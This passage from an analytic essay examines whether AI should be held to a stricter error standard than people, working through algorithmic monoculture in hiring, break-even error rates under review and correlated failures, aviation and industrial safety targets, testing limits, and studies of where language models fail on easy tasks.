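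A small example shows why sharing an algorithm helps. Two firms have 25 jobs each, and 100 equally good applicants are split evenly over which firm they prefer. If the firms share an algorithm, both make offers to the same 50 people, who all get their first choice. If the firms score applicants independently, each has to make offers to about 29 people to fill its jobs. About nine people receive both offers, and 41 receive only one and have to accept it even if they prefer the other firm. The firms still hire 50 people, but only about 29 get their first choice. Sharing the algorithm doesn't reduce the number hired because each firm lowers its cutoff from roughly the top 29% of scores to the top 50%.

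A shared algorithm leaves employers and some of the strongest applicants worse off. When firms score applicants independently, an applicant's best score across all the firms determines whether they find a job. Peng and Garg describe two applicants whose scores are so noisy that the weaker one outscores the stronger 25% of the time. As the number of independent scores grows, the chance that the weaker applicant has the higher best score shrinks towards zero, provided that extreme scoring errors are rare enough. With many firms, strong applicants are then almost certain to find work, whereas one unlucky score from a shared algorithm can leave them without a job. The shared algorithm gives them a better chance of their first choice but a worse chance of any job, so a cautious applicant might reasonably prefer independent scoring.

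A shared score also helps people who can't afford many applications. An extra application gives an applicant another chance of a high score only when firms judge independently. In US college admissions, students who submitted 15 or more applications through the Common App in 2021–22 were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

The result depends on the fixed number of places. A bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard, so a mistake that lenders share about a borrower may mean one fewer loan. Like the 2021 proof, the result doesn't carry over directly to diagnosis. Peng and Garg also say their results don't address the risk that one biased algorithm spreads its bias across a market. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) adds that inequality may grow if firms' rankings agree more closely for one group than for another. In Peng and Garg's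 terms, people whose scores vary more between firms have more chances to score high enough at one of them.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a shared algorithm could avoid the harm to employers by averaging many separate evaluations. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired the best people. Firms with independent evaluations came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worse. But someone would have to pay for the evaluations and persuade rivals to pool them. Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, in their view, is that it can limit what employers learn about candidates. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that person, and when everyone uses the same platform, nobody discovers the mistake.

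### Whether enough accuracy makes the pattern irrelevant

Ruth, the assessor who marks her doubtful claims, makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims, and her supervisor corrects most of them. A system that made one error in 10,000 claims would do less harm than Ruth, even if nobody could predict that error or catch it afterwards, unless the error was far more serious than hers. Some safety rules already rely on errors being rare. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. On this view, the best response to strange errors is to make AI so accurate that there are too few of them to matter.

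Rabanser and colleagues discuss a version of this argument as an objection to their own work on reliability. They agree that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully state full confidence in every answer. But they call the argument "practically vacuous" for current models, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to stay true because researchers keep designing harder tests. Until models are perfect, they argue, predictable failure is valuable because developers can investigate the tasks on which a model reliably fails and add safeguards for them.

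Their reply sets too high a standard, because the argument only requires errors to be rare enough for a particular job. An insurer's claims don't become harder to process when researchers write a harder test. Rabanser and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that the more autonomy a system has, the more reliable an organisation needs it to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable on its own. An organisation that responds to better accuracy by removing the checker or handing over harder work can lose much of the safety it gained. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of new models, so accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability.

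Someone also has to show that errors are that rare. If a system makes no errors on n random test cases, statisticians can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Showing that it makes fewer than one error in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an error. The answer key has to be even more accurate than the system, and assessors who err on 1% of claims would put about 300 wrong answers into it. Kalra and Groves had the same difficulty with self-driving cars. They knew of no accepted way to tell whether a model was nearly perfect, or even whether it was safer than a human driver.

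### The claims of fact that a common standard needs

The case for a common standard depends on these claims about people and machines:

1. In the same work, and after the usual checks, errors by trained people do at least as much harm as errors by the AI that would replace them. Measuring this directly would go a long way towards settling the question for that job.
2. Trained people are confidently wrong, and wrong on routine cases, about as often as AI systems with the same error rate.
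3. Professionals with the same training fail on the same cases as one another about as often as AI systems do, after allowing for the difficulty of the cases.
4. Tests before use reveal most of the serious faults that an AI system will have in use, and people outside the company can carry out or check those tests.
5. Developers can correct a fault in every copy without creating others as bad, and can do so before the fault has done more harm than people would have done in the same time.
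6. On real high-stakes work, AI errors are, or soon will be, so rare that they would do less harm than human errors even if nobody caught any of them. Only the argument that accuracy makes the pattern irrelevant needs this claim.

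## How detection and correlation change the error rate that work can tolerate

Supporters of the stricter standard say that AI should make fewer errors than people, but they rarely say how many fewer. The answer depends on what share of the errors reviewers catch and how often workers fail on the same cases, and simple algebra gives it once both have been measured. The worked examples use hypothetical rates.

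### Errors that get past a reviewer

If a worker's error rate is *p* and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors, an error gets through in *p*(1 − *d*) of all cases.

Suppose a person gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers catch 90% of those errors. In 10,000 cases, the person makes 200 errors and 20 get through, which is 0.2% of cases. Now suppose an AI system gets 0.5% of cases wrong, but reviewers catch only half of its errors. In the same number of cases, it makes 50 errors and 25 get through, or 0.25%. Replacing the person with the AI would cut errors by three-quarters, but slightly more errors would get past review.

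Human and AI work are equally safe when reviewers miss errors in the same share of cases. If people make errors in 2% of cases and reviewers miss 10% of those errors, 0.2% of cases contain a missed error. If reviewers miss 50% of AI errors, the AI reaches the same 0.2% with an error rate of 0.4%. In general, the break-even error rate for AI is the human error rate times the share of human errors that reviewers miss, divided by the share of AI errors that they miss.

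Since the formula depends on misses, a small drop in detection matters a great deal when detection is good. If reviewers catch 90% of human errors and 80% of AI errors, they miss twice the share of the AI's errors, so the AI must make half as many to break even. If they catch 50% and 40%, the AI's error rate needs to be only about a sixth lower. There is a limit to how strict the standard can become. Even if reviewers caught none of the AI's errors, it would break even with the person in the first example at an error rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the human rate. In an office where reviewers catch only 30% of human errors, that break-even rate is 1.4%. Detection is therefore a strong reason to require a lower error rate from AI where human review works well, but a fairly weak one where people's work goes out mostly unchecked.

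The same arithmetic helps answer a question Schneier and Sanders left open: how much does it matter if only some AI errors are strange? Suppose reviewers catch 90% of familiar errors but 20% of strange ones. If one AI error in ten is strange, reviewers miss 17% of all AI errors and the break-even rate is about 1.2%, compared with 2% for the person. If half are strange, reviewers miss 45% and the break-even rate falls to 0.44%.

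If an AI error that gets through does twice as much damage as a human one, the break-even rate halves. The detection rate may also fall as errors become rarer, because reviewers may stop looking so hard. If an AI's error rate drops from 0.4% to 0.2% while reviewers go from catching half its errors to catching none, the AI is no safer than before, because errors still get through at a rate of 0.2%.

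### Two workers on the same case

Take two workers who each have an error rate of *p*. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in *p*² of cases. If they always err together, both are wrong in *p* of cases. The gap between those extremes is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*), and error correlation, *r*, is the fraction of the gap that the pair covers. The chance that both are wrong is therefore

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

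At an error rate of 1%, two workers with unrelated errors both fail on 0.01% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both fail on about 0.5% of cases, roughly fifty times as many. To get back to 0.01% at that correlation, each worker would need an error rate of about 0.02%, one-fiftieth of the original rate.

Much smaller correlations matter too. At a 1% error rate, a correlation of 0.01 doubles joint failures, from about one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The correlation that doubles them is roughly equal to the error rate, so the more accurate the workers are, the less correlation it takes to double their joint failures.

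Correlation can also be treated as a lower detection rate. Suppose the second worker does each case afresh and catches the first worker's error whenever the second answer is right. The second worker's detection rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), where *p* is each worker's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. If *p* is 1%, the detection rate is 99% when the errors are unrelated and 49.5% when the correlation is 0.5. A second worker who gets 99% of all cases right can therefore miss about half of the first worker's errors.

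If someone compares the two answers, as with the assessors' files, an error goes undetected only when both workers give the same wrong answer. With a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on about 50 cases in 10,000. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, about 17 of those cases will go undetected and the rest will show up as disagreements. In a yes-or-no decision, two wrong answers always match, so all 50 will go undetected.

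A manager who judges the check by how often the two workers disagree will be misled, because when their errors are correlated, they disagree less often but far more errors get through. In a yes-or-no task, workers with unrelated errors disagree on 198 cases in 10,000 and are both wrong on one. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they disagree on only 99 cases and are both wrong on 50.

The table shows how accurate two AI systems would have to be to replace two people who are each wrong on 2% of cases. It gives the error rate at which both systems would fail on the same case as often as both people would.

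| | AI correlation 0.3 | AI correlation 0.5 | AI correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's errors unrelated | 0.13% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| People's correlation 0.1 | 0.77% | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| People's correlation 0.3 | 2% | 1.24% | 0.89% |

The correlation between people's errors matters more here than the correlation between AI errors. In the middle column, the required AI error rate is 0.08% if people's errors are assumed to be uncorrelated and 1.24%, about fifteen times as high, if their correlation is assumed to be 0.3. Measurements of AI alone are therefore not enough to derive a required error rate.

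An AI's strange errors can make it useful as a second reader. Suppose the person who errs on 2% of cases is paired with an AI that errs on 0.5%, and their errors are unrelated because the AI's mistakes are so unlike a person's. Both will then be wrong on 0.01% of cases. Two such people, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, would both be wrong on 0.24%. But the person has to work each case before seeing the AI's answer. A person who only reads the AI's answer and looks for something odd is a reviewer, so the detection rate from the earlier formula applies.

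### Many copies at once

Suppose 1,000 clinics each use a copy of the same system to handle one urgent case a day, and each copy has a 1% chance of getting its case wrong. The expected number of failures is ten a day whether or not the copies tend to fail together, because the expected total is the sum of the expected failures at each clinic.

Correlation changes how far the daily total strays from ten. Statisticians measure that spread by the variance, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a single copy. With *N* copies and unrelated failures, the variance of the total is *N* × *p*(1 − *p*). When failures are correlated, each copy's link with each of the other *N* − 1 copies adds a further *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance becomes

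*N* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

If the clinics' failures are unrelated, the daily number of failures has a variance of 9.9. The standard deviation, its square root, is about 3, so most days will bring between 7 and 13 failures. A correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by about 101 and raises the standard deviation to about 32.

Since the total can't fall below zero, a standard deviation of 32 around an average of ten means that some days have far more than ten failures. For example, there might be no failures on ten days out of eleven and about 110 on the eleventh, perhaps because a laboratory changes the layout of its reports and a ninth of the copies misread them. Someone who watched the clinics for a week might well see no failures.

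The same bracket, 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*, determines the effective number of judgments, which is how many independent judgments a group of correlated ones is worth. Averaging *N* independent judgments divides their variance by *N*. If the judgments are correlated, averaging divides it only by

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

Ten judgments with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones. Adding more never raises the effective number above 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

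*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested this limit with copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The copies bet on the answers to questions, and the market price served as the group's forecast. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. With five to 40 copies, the market was right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy. All the copies were right, or all were wrong, far more often than chance would produce. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the questions, which were about popular misconceptions, may have raised the correlation. But the formula doesn't depend on the subject, and the measured effective number of independent forecasters stayed close to what it predicts.

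The effective number describes how much averaging helps but doesn't measure how good the judgments are. One excellent doctor may well be more accurate than the average of ten mediocre ones whose errors are unrelated.

### When correlation matters and when it doesn't

If each failure harms a different person by about the same amount, and nobody relies on one worker to catch another's errors, total harm depends only on the expected number of failures that get through. A thousand small billing errors spread over a year do about as much harm as a thousand in one afternoon. For such work, an organisation can compare the rate of failures that get through, *p*(1 − *d*), for people and AI and ignore correlation.

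Redundancy is the most obvious exception, as the joint-failure formula shows. Limited capacity to respond is another. Suppose the clinics have a team that can fix 20 failures a day. If failures are unrelated, more than 20 occur on fewer than two days in 1,000, so the team can fix nearly all of them. With the same error rate and the same team, if 110 failures instead arrive together every eleventh day, about 90 of them, or four in five, have to wait.

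Correlation also matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. A city might manage with ten ambulances misdirected, but 100 at once could leave it with none to send to a fire. In a rough model where harm grows with the square of the daily total, ten times as many failures do 100 times the harm. The average harm to the clinics is then about ten times as high at a correlation of 0.1 as it is when failures are unrelated.

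Finally, correlation can cause the same person to be failed repeatedly, as with Juan's ten refusals. The average number of wrongful refusals per applicant stays the same, but fewer people receive them.

In some work, correlation between errors reduces harm. If a job has two steps and an error in either one ruins it, fewer jobs are ruined when both errors fall on the same job. At a 1% error rate per step, unrelated errors ruin 1.99% of jobs, while errors with a correlation of 0.5 ruin about 1.5%. Similarly, if a single failure anywhere closed all the clinics for the day, unrelated failures would close them almost every day, but failures that came in one large batch would close them one day in eleven.

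### Common causes in safety engineering

Engineers who install duplicate pumps or sensors have long had to deal with failures that are not independent, because one flood or one design mistake can disable both units. The most widely used way of allowing for this is the beta factor. It divides each unit's failures into a share β, whose causes disable every unit at once, and a remainder that strikes units separately. If each of two units fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is about

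β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

With *p* at 1% and β at 10%, that is 0.1% plus 0.008%, or 0.108%. The correlation formula with *r* at 0.1 gives 0.109%. When failures are rare, β and *r* are almost interchangeable.

The beta factor shows why adding more copies stops helping. A third unit removes most of the 0.008% but none of the 0.1%, and further units don't reduce the 0.1% either. With β at 10%, duplication can't reduce failures by more than a factor of ten. The practical advice is therefore to lower β by separating the units or making them different. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, includes a method for estimating β. Analysts of nuclear plants often use more detailed models in which a common cause can disable only some of the units, such as two pumps out of four.

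Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, no single failure, however unlikely, may lead to a catastrophe. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The guidance's list of possible common causes includes shared power supplies, fires, leaking fluids, and errors in specification, design and maintenance. An organisation that followed this rule could not count two copies of one language model as two safeguards, because a fault in the weights would be in both. It could count models from two companies only if it had evidence that they fail independently.

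The FAA also limits how long a hidden fault may last. In one of its worked examples, an accident requires two failures, one obvious and one that nobody would notice until the next inspection. The hidden fault occurs four times per million hours, and inspections are 1,000 hours apart, so there is up to a 0.4% chance that it is present. The chance of both failures on one flight is one in a billion, but the design still fails the test because the chance of the hidden fault alone must not exceed 0.1%. Inspections every 250 hours would meet that limit without making the part more reliable, which is equivalent to raising the detection rate for an AI system without lowering its error rate.

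### Numerical targets

The FAA sets stricter limits for worse outcomes. The figures are averages per flight hour for each way in which a system can fail.

| Failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

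Each step up in severity cuts the acceptable probability by a factor of 100. A single required error rate for an AI system would not adjust for severity, because it would count a misspelt name and a tenfold overdose as one error each.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators arrived at the limit of one in a billion. Aircraft systems had accounted for about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and regulators aimed for fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 ways of failing fatally and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion flight hours. The target for new aircraft was therefore about four times better than the record of the old ones. This is a precedent for requiring a new technology to improve on what it replaces, though in this case the old technology was also a machine.

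The FAA warns against relying on the numbers alone. A calculated probability below one in a billion does not satisfy the rule if experience shows that the failure can happen, and the calculations cover only hazards that engineers can control statistically.

Aviation has no equivalent table for people. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, accepts that well-trained and rested crews will make errors and that no validated method can reliably predict how often. Equipment must help crews notice their errors and recover from them, or else prevent the errors or limit their effects. Aviation thus already holds machines to a numerical standard that it doesn't apply to people. It does so because engineers can calculate failure rates for machines but not for people, rather than because it considers machine errors worse. An AI system that makes the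 kind of judgments a pilot makes fits neither approach very well.

The FAA lets manufacturers count a crew's ability to deal with a failure to some extent, but not as a substitute for sound design. Manufacturers also have to consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch AI errors could do the same by calculating *p*(1 − *d*) with *d* set to zero, as if the reviewers caught no errors.

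Industrial standards are closer to ordinary casework because some of their limits are per use instead of per hour. IEC 61508 has four levels for safety functions that operate only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown. At the first level, the function may fail dangerously in up to one use in ten. Each further level is ten times stricter, and the fourth requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 uses. A person whose errors get through in 0.2% of cases would be at the second level if all those errors were dangerous.

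### How many trials it takes

The lower the target error rate, the more test cases it takes to show that a system meets it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent test cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A test with no errors is good evidence against an error rate of *p* if that chance is below 5%. This takes about 3/*p* cases, the rule mentioned earlier.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
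|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.4% | 750 |
| 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A system that is good enough can easily fail such a test. One with a true error rate of 0.2%, half the break-even rate of 0.4%, has a 22% chance of getting through 750 cases without an error. After one error, the tester needs about 1,190 cases in total to support the same claim, and after two errors, about 1,570.

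Testing of this kind is impractical at aviation's reliability targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. Littlewood likewise concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

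Repairing faults during the test doesn't solve this problem, because each repair leaves rarer faults that take longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating that trend, they estimate that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

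Casework is much easier to test than flight control. A flight-control program handles at least ten inputs a second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system made only one decision a day, and each decision took a tenth of a second to test, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 months. An insurer or a hospital can also tolerate a much higher failure rate. The program that failed on 0.08% of inputs after six repairs would be well below a break-even rate of 0.4%. The main delay in testing casework is checking whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

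Independence is harder to establish than accuracy. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that each fail on one run in a million, with a majority vote to decide the output. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. By the rule above, supporting the figure for each version takes 3 million clean runs, but supporting the joint figure directly takes a trillion. Engineers who multiply the individual rates are assuming independence without having tested it, and they may well be wrong. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, human programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

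At the error rates of an ordinary office, a large correlation is easy to detect. If two workers each err on 1% of 10,000 cases, they should both err on about one case if their errors are independent, so 50 joint errors would clearly show a correlation. A correlation of 0.01 would produce about two joint errors, and detecting it would take perhaps 100,000 cases. Such a small correlation matters only to an organisation that needs joint failures to be extremely rare.

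All these trial counts assume that the test cases are independent. Running one model 300 times on the same 100 files does not produce 30,000 independent trials, and even different files tend to fail together if they are similar. If 30,000 files come in batches of 100, and failures within a batch have a correlation of 0.1, the effective-number formula gives the equivalent of about 2,750 independent cases. A test with no failures would then support a claimed error rate of about 0.1%, not 0.01%. Pan and colleagues note that records of AI failures in use can vary more than independent failures would, so a tester who ignores the clustering will be too confident. They also treat test evidence as valid only for the configuration that produced it, so when a developer changes the model, the instructions or the tools, someone has to repeat the affected tests.

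## Whether AI fails on cases that people expect to be easy

The case for a stricter standard relies partly on AI showing more difficulty discordance than people, with more failures on cases that look easy. Showing such a pattern requires measuring what people expect, because examples of failures are not enough. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did this for 32 language models released between 2020 and 2023 in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024). Ten models were from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BLOOM, an open project.

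### Expected difficulty and actual errors

The researchers tested the models on five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions, and editing or reformatting information, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. In the first of two human studies, participants attempted some of the questions and estimated how hard they were. For each kind of task except the science questions, which already had human difficulty ratings, the researchers then looked for a feature that tracked those estimates, such as the number of carries in a sum. They converted all the difficulty measures to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 35 means that people expect 35% of people to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, a three-letter anagram 18, and a 16-letter anagram 97.

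The researchers asked the models each question in 15 wordings and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers include refusals, hedges and replies that don't address the question.

Models nearly always got more questions wrong as the expected difficulty rose, so human expectations were a fairly good guide to where models would fail. But models were still far from perfect on easy questions. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest ones right. GPT-4 was almost flawless on science questions of low and medium difficulty, but no model did this well anywhere else. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on medium and hard questions.

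Newer models also avoided fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. GPT-4 avoided hardly any. Models didn't avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones, so users couldn't rely on them to decline the questions they were likely to get wrong. The older models were less cautious than their avoidance rates suggest, because many of the responses counted as avoidance made no sense as answers. But users are less likely to act on nonsense than on a plausible wrong answer, which gives no sign that it is wrong.

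In the second human study, participants saw questions with a model's answers and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, though rarely on easy sums and many of the anagrams, where checking an answer takes little effort. They could tell when a question was hard, but they didn't reject answers to hard questions any more often. Most of the participants were not experts, so the result is weak evidence of how well a radiologist would review a scan report.

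Zhou and colleagues also scored each model on difficulty concordance, which is highest when a model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Models with further training to follow instructions scored lower than the raw ones. A lower score isn't necessarily bad, because a model can lose points by improving. If it still gets 95% of easy questions right but goes from 10% to 70% on hard ones, its score falls because the gap between easy and hard questions has narrowed, even though it makes no new errors.

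Better arithmetic can do harm by changing what people use a model for. Early models failed at 20 + 183, so nobody used them for sums. Once a model can add 50-digit numbers, people start to treat it as a calculator, even though it still gets 3913 + 92 wrong.

The study doesn't show that models are worse than people in this respect, because it doesn't compare them with people who make the same number of errors. Participants expected human errors even at the easy end of the study's scale, where they thought about one person in five would fail to rearrange three letters.

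Zhou and colleagues suspect that the pattern comes from what developers reward. Training material increasingly includes difficult examples, and people who rate answers have tended to penalise hedging. If so, developers could change the pattern. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes follow-up work by one of the researchers, in which a model outputs "I don't know" whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. The aim is a "safe operating area" in which every easy question gets either a right answer or "I don't know".

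None of the 32 models used outside tools or the long written reasoning that later became standard. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, Zhou and colleagues posted examples of the same faults in them. One, o1-preview, unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". These examples, which the researchers call anecdotal, show that such failures persisted, but not how often they happened.

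### How people decide where to trust a model

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) explain how a model can do at least as well as another on every question and still do worse in use. Suppose one model answers every arithmetic question correctly but no other questions. A second model can also answer every question on multivariable calculus, but none on single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The second model is never worse than the first on any question.

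A user who tries the first model soon learns to give it only arithmetic. If there are 100 questions of each of the three kinds, the user gives it 100 and it answers them all correctly. The second model does well on arithmetic and advanced calculus, so the user assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 300 questions. It answers 200 correctly, twice as many as the first model, but its error rate in use is 33% instead of zero. If wrong answers do serious harm, the user would have been better off with the weaker model.

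To find out how people generalise from one answer to another, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. A small language model trained on the judgments could predict which pairs would change people's minds with an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance.

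The researchers then used this small model to stand in for users and scored eight language models on how well their results matched users' beliefs. If a user thinks a model has probability *b* of being right, the score is *b* when the model is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong. The weight α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. A user with weight α should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99.

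On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored lowest, with 0.379, while a much smaller model called Alpaca scored highest, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The reversal is weak evidence for this because the gap at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs are predictions rather than real users' decisions.

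In one study, Llama-2 worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical question. Seeing the first answer in each pair had made people more confident that the model would get the second right. The study doesn't report how often people misjudge a colleague in the same way, and people may learn a model's habits after seeing more than one answer.

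### The consultants' experiment

In a 2023 experiment on misplaced trust at work, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). On tasks that suited the model, such as developing ideas for a new product, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality.

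Another task required the consultants to combine figures from a spreadsheet with remarks from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

The researchers had chosen that task because GPT-4 would give a convincing wrong answer to it. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, writes in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, on One Useful Thing, that they had trouble finding any task at which skilled consultants would reliably beat the model. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a hidden gap in the model's abilities can do when someone relies on it for such a task, but not how common such gaps are. About 15% of the consultants working without AI also got the answer wrong.

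### Easy questions for current models

Models have since caught up with people on some of the old tests. One is SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations that are meant to be easy for people. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reports a human average of about 84%, based on only nine people. On SimpleBench's own leaderboard, o1-preview scored 41.7% and Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 76.4%. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 86.6%, according to the AI site Tabbit.

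Strong models were still failing other easy questions in 2026. Early that year, people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that nearly all of them got it wrong, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) investigates why models recommend walking to a car wash. Six of the seven models it tested preferred walking in all six wordings of the question. The researchers then varied the distance and compared the results with those for a trip to a coffee shop. Driving is the right answer at any distance, since the car has to be at the car wash. But the models shifted from walking to driving as the distance grew, much as they did for the coffee shop, though they started somewhat closer to driving. They weighed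 the need to bring the car against the short distance, when that need alone should have decided the answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, because the stated distance outweighs an unstated requirement.

People get this question wrong too. When 10,000 people answered it in Wunderlich's test, only 71.5% correctly chose to drive. Some of the others may have been clicking without reading, but inattention is a common cause of human error at work too. The result is a reason to be wary of tests whose makers assume, without checking, that people would do well. For example, *BrainBench* (2026) has 100 commonsense questions designed to be trivial for people, and all eight models got three of them wrong on every attempt. *BrainBench* acknowledges that it includes no formal human comparison.

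GPT-5.2 makes errors on some simple symbol tasks. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) tests a model on every problem of a given type, from the smallest upwards, until it makes an error. The largest size it completes without an error is its "zero-error horizon". GPT-5.2 could tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even in every string of up to four binary digits, but failed on 11000. It also judged a string of 11 brackets to be balanced, although an odd number of brackets can't be balanced. It correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 126, a total of 15,876 problems, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82.

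Few people could do that many multiplications in their heads without a mistake, and the wrong answer looks like an ordinary carrying error. The model also had to answer at once, without written working or a calculator. The failure on 11000 is much stranger, since a child could count the 1s. Sato reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 often failed on the brackets as well, so extra working didn't always help.

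### Pictures, and getting it right every time

The largest remaining gap between people and AI is in vision. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 problems that require looking back and forth across an image, such as following a rope through a tangle or counting the fields in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per problem. GPT-5.5 got 10.6% right and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. The models undercounted crowded scenes and lost track of paths within a step or two. When asked what differed between two panels, they usually answered that nothing did.

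More reasoning made little difference. Letting the models write and run their own image-processing code raised the best score to 50.6%, but took 12 to 15 minutes per problem. The code often misread shadows or textures, and the models missed these errors even when they were obvious in the marked-up image.

In a more everyday example, the best model in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

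These are clear cases of difficulty discordance, but they don't all make a system dangerous to use. It is easy to notice when a model fails on nine visual problems in ten, and a manager can stop giving it such work. A model that succeeds nearly every time poses a different problem, because its users stop expecting failure.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam*, released in November 2026, measures that second kind. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 sets of four closely related prompts and gave them to 18 current models. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The same five scored 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently across a set.

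Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four prompts in a row right only 89% of the time. Each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every set, which suggests that they could do the tasks, but not consistently. Pictures accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

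### Rarer, or only harder to find

The exam's failure rates of 2% to 4% overstate how often a model would fail on elementary tasks in general, because its prompts are not a fair sample of such tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed on it at least once in four attempts, and they also required that a failure be surprising. The scores are still good for comparing models.

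Tests built like this can't show whether such failures are becoming rarer. Suppose one model fails on one easy task in 50 and its successor on one in 1,000. If researchers write a new test for each model and keep only the questions it gets wrong, both models will look equally bad, although the second fails one-twentieth as often. The researchers will just have to search longer for its errors. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is now offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail. This suggests that good examples take some effort to find, but it doesn't show how much harm the remaining failures do.

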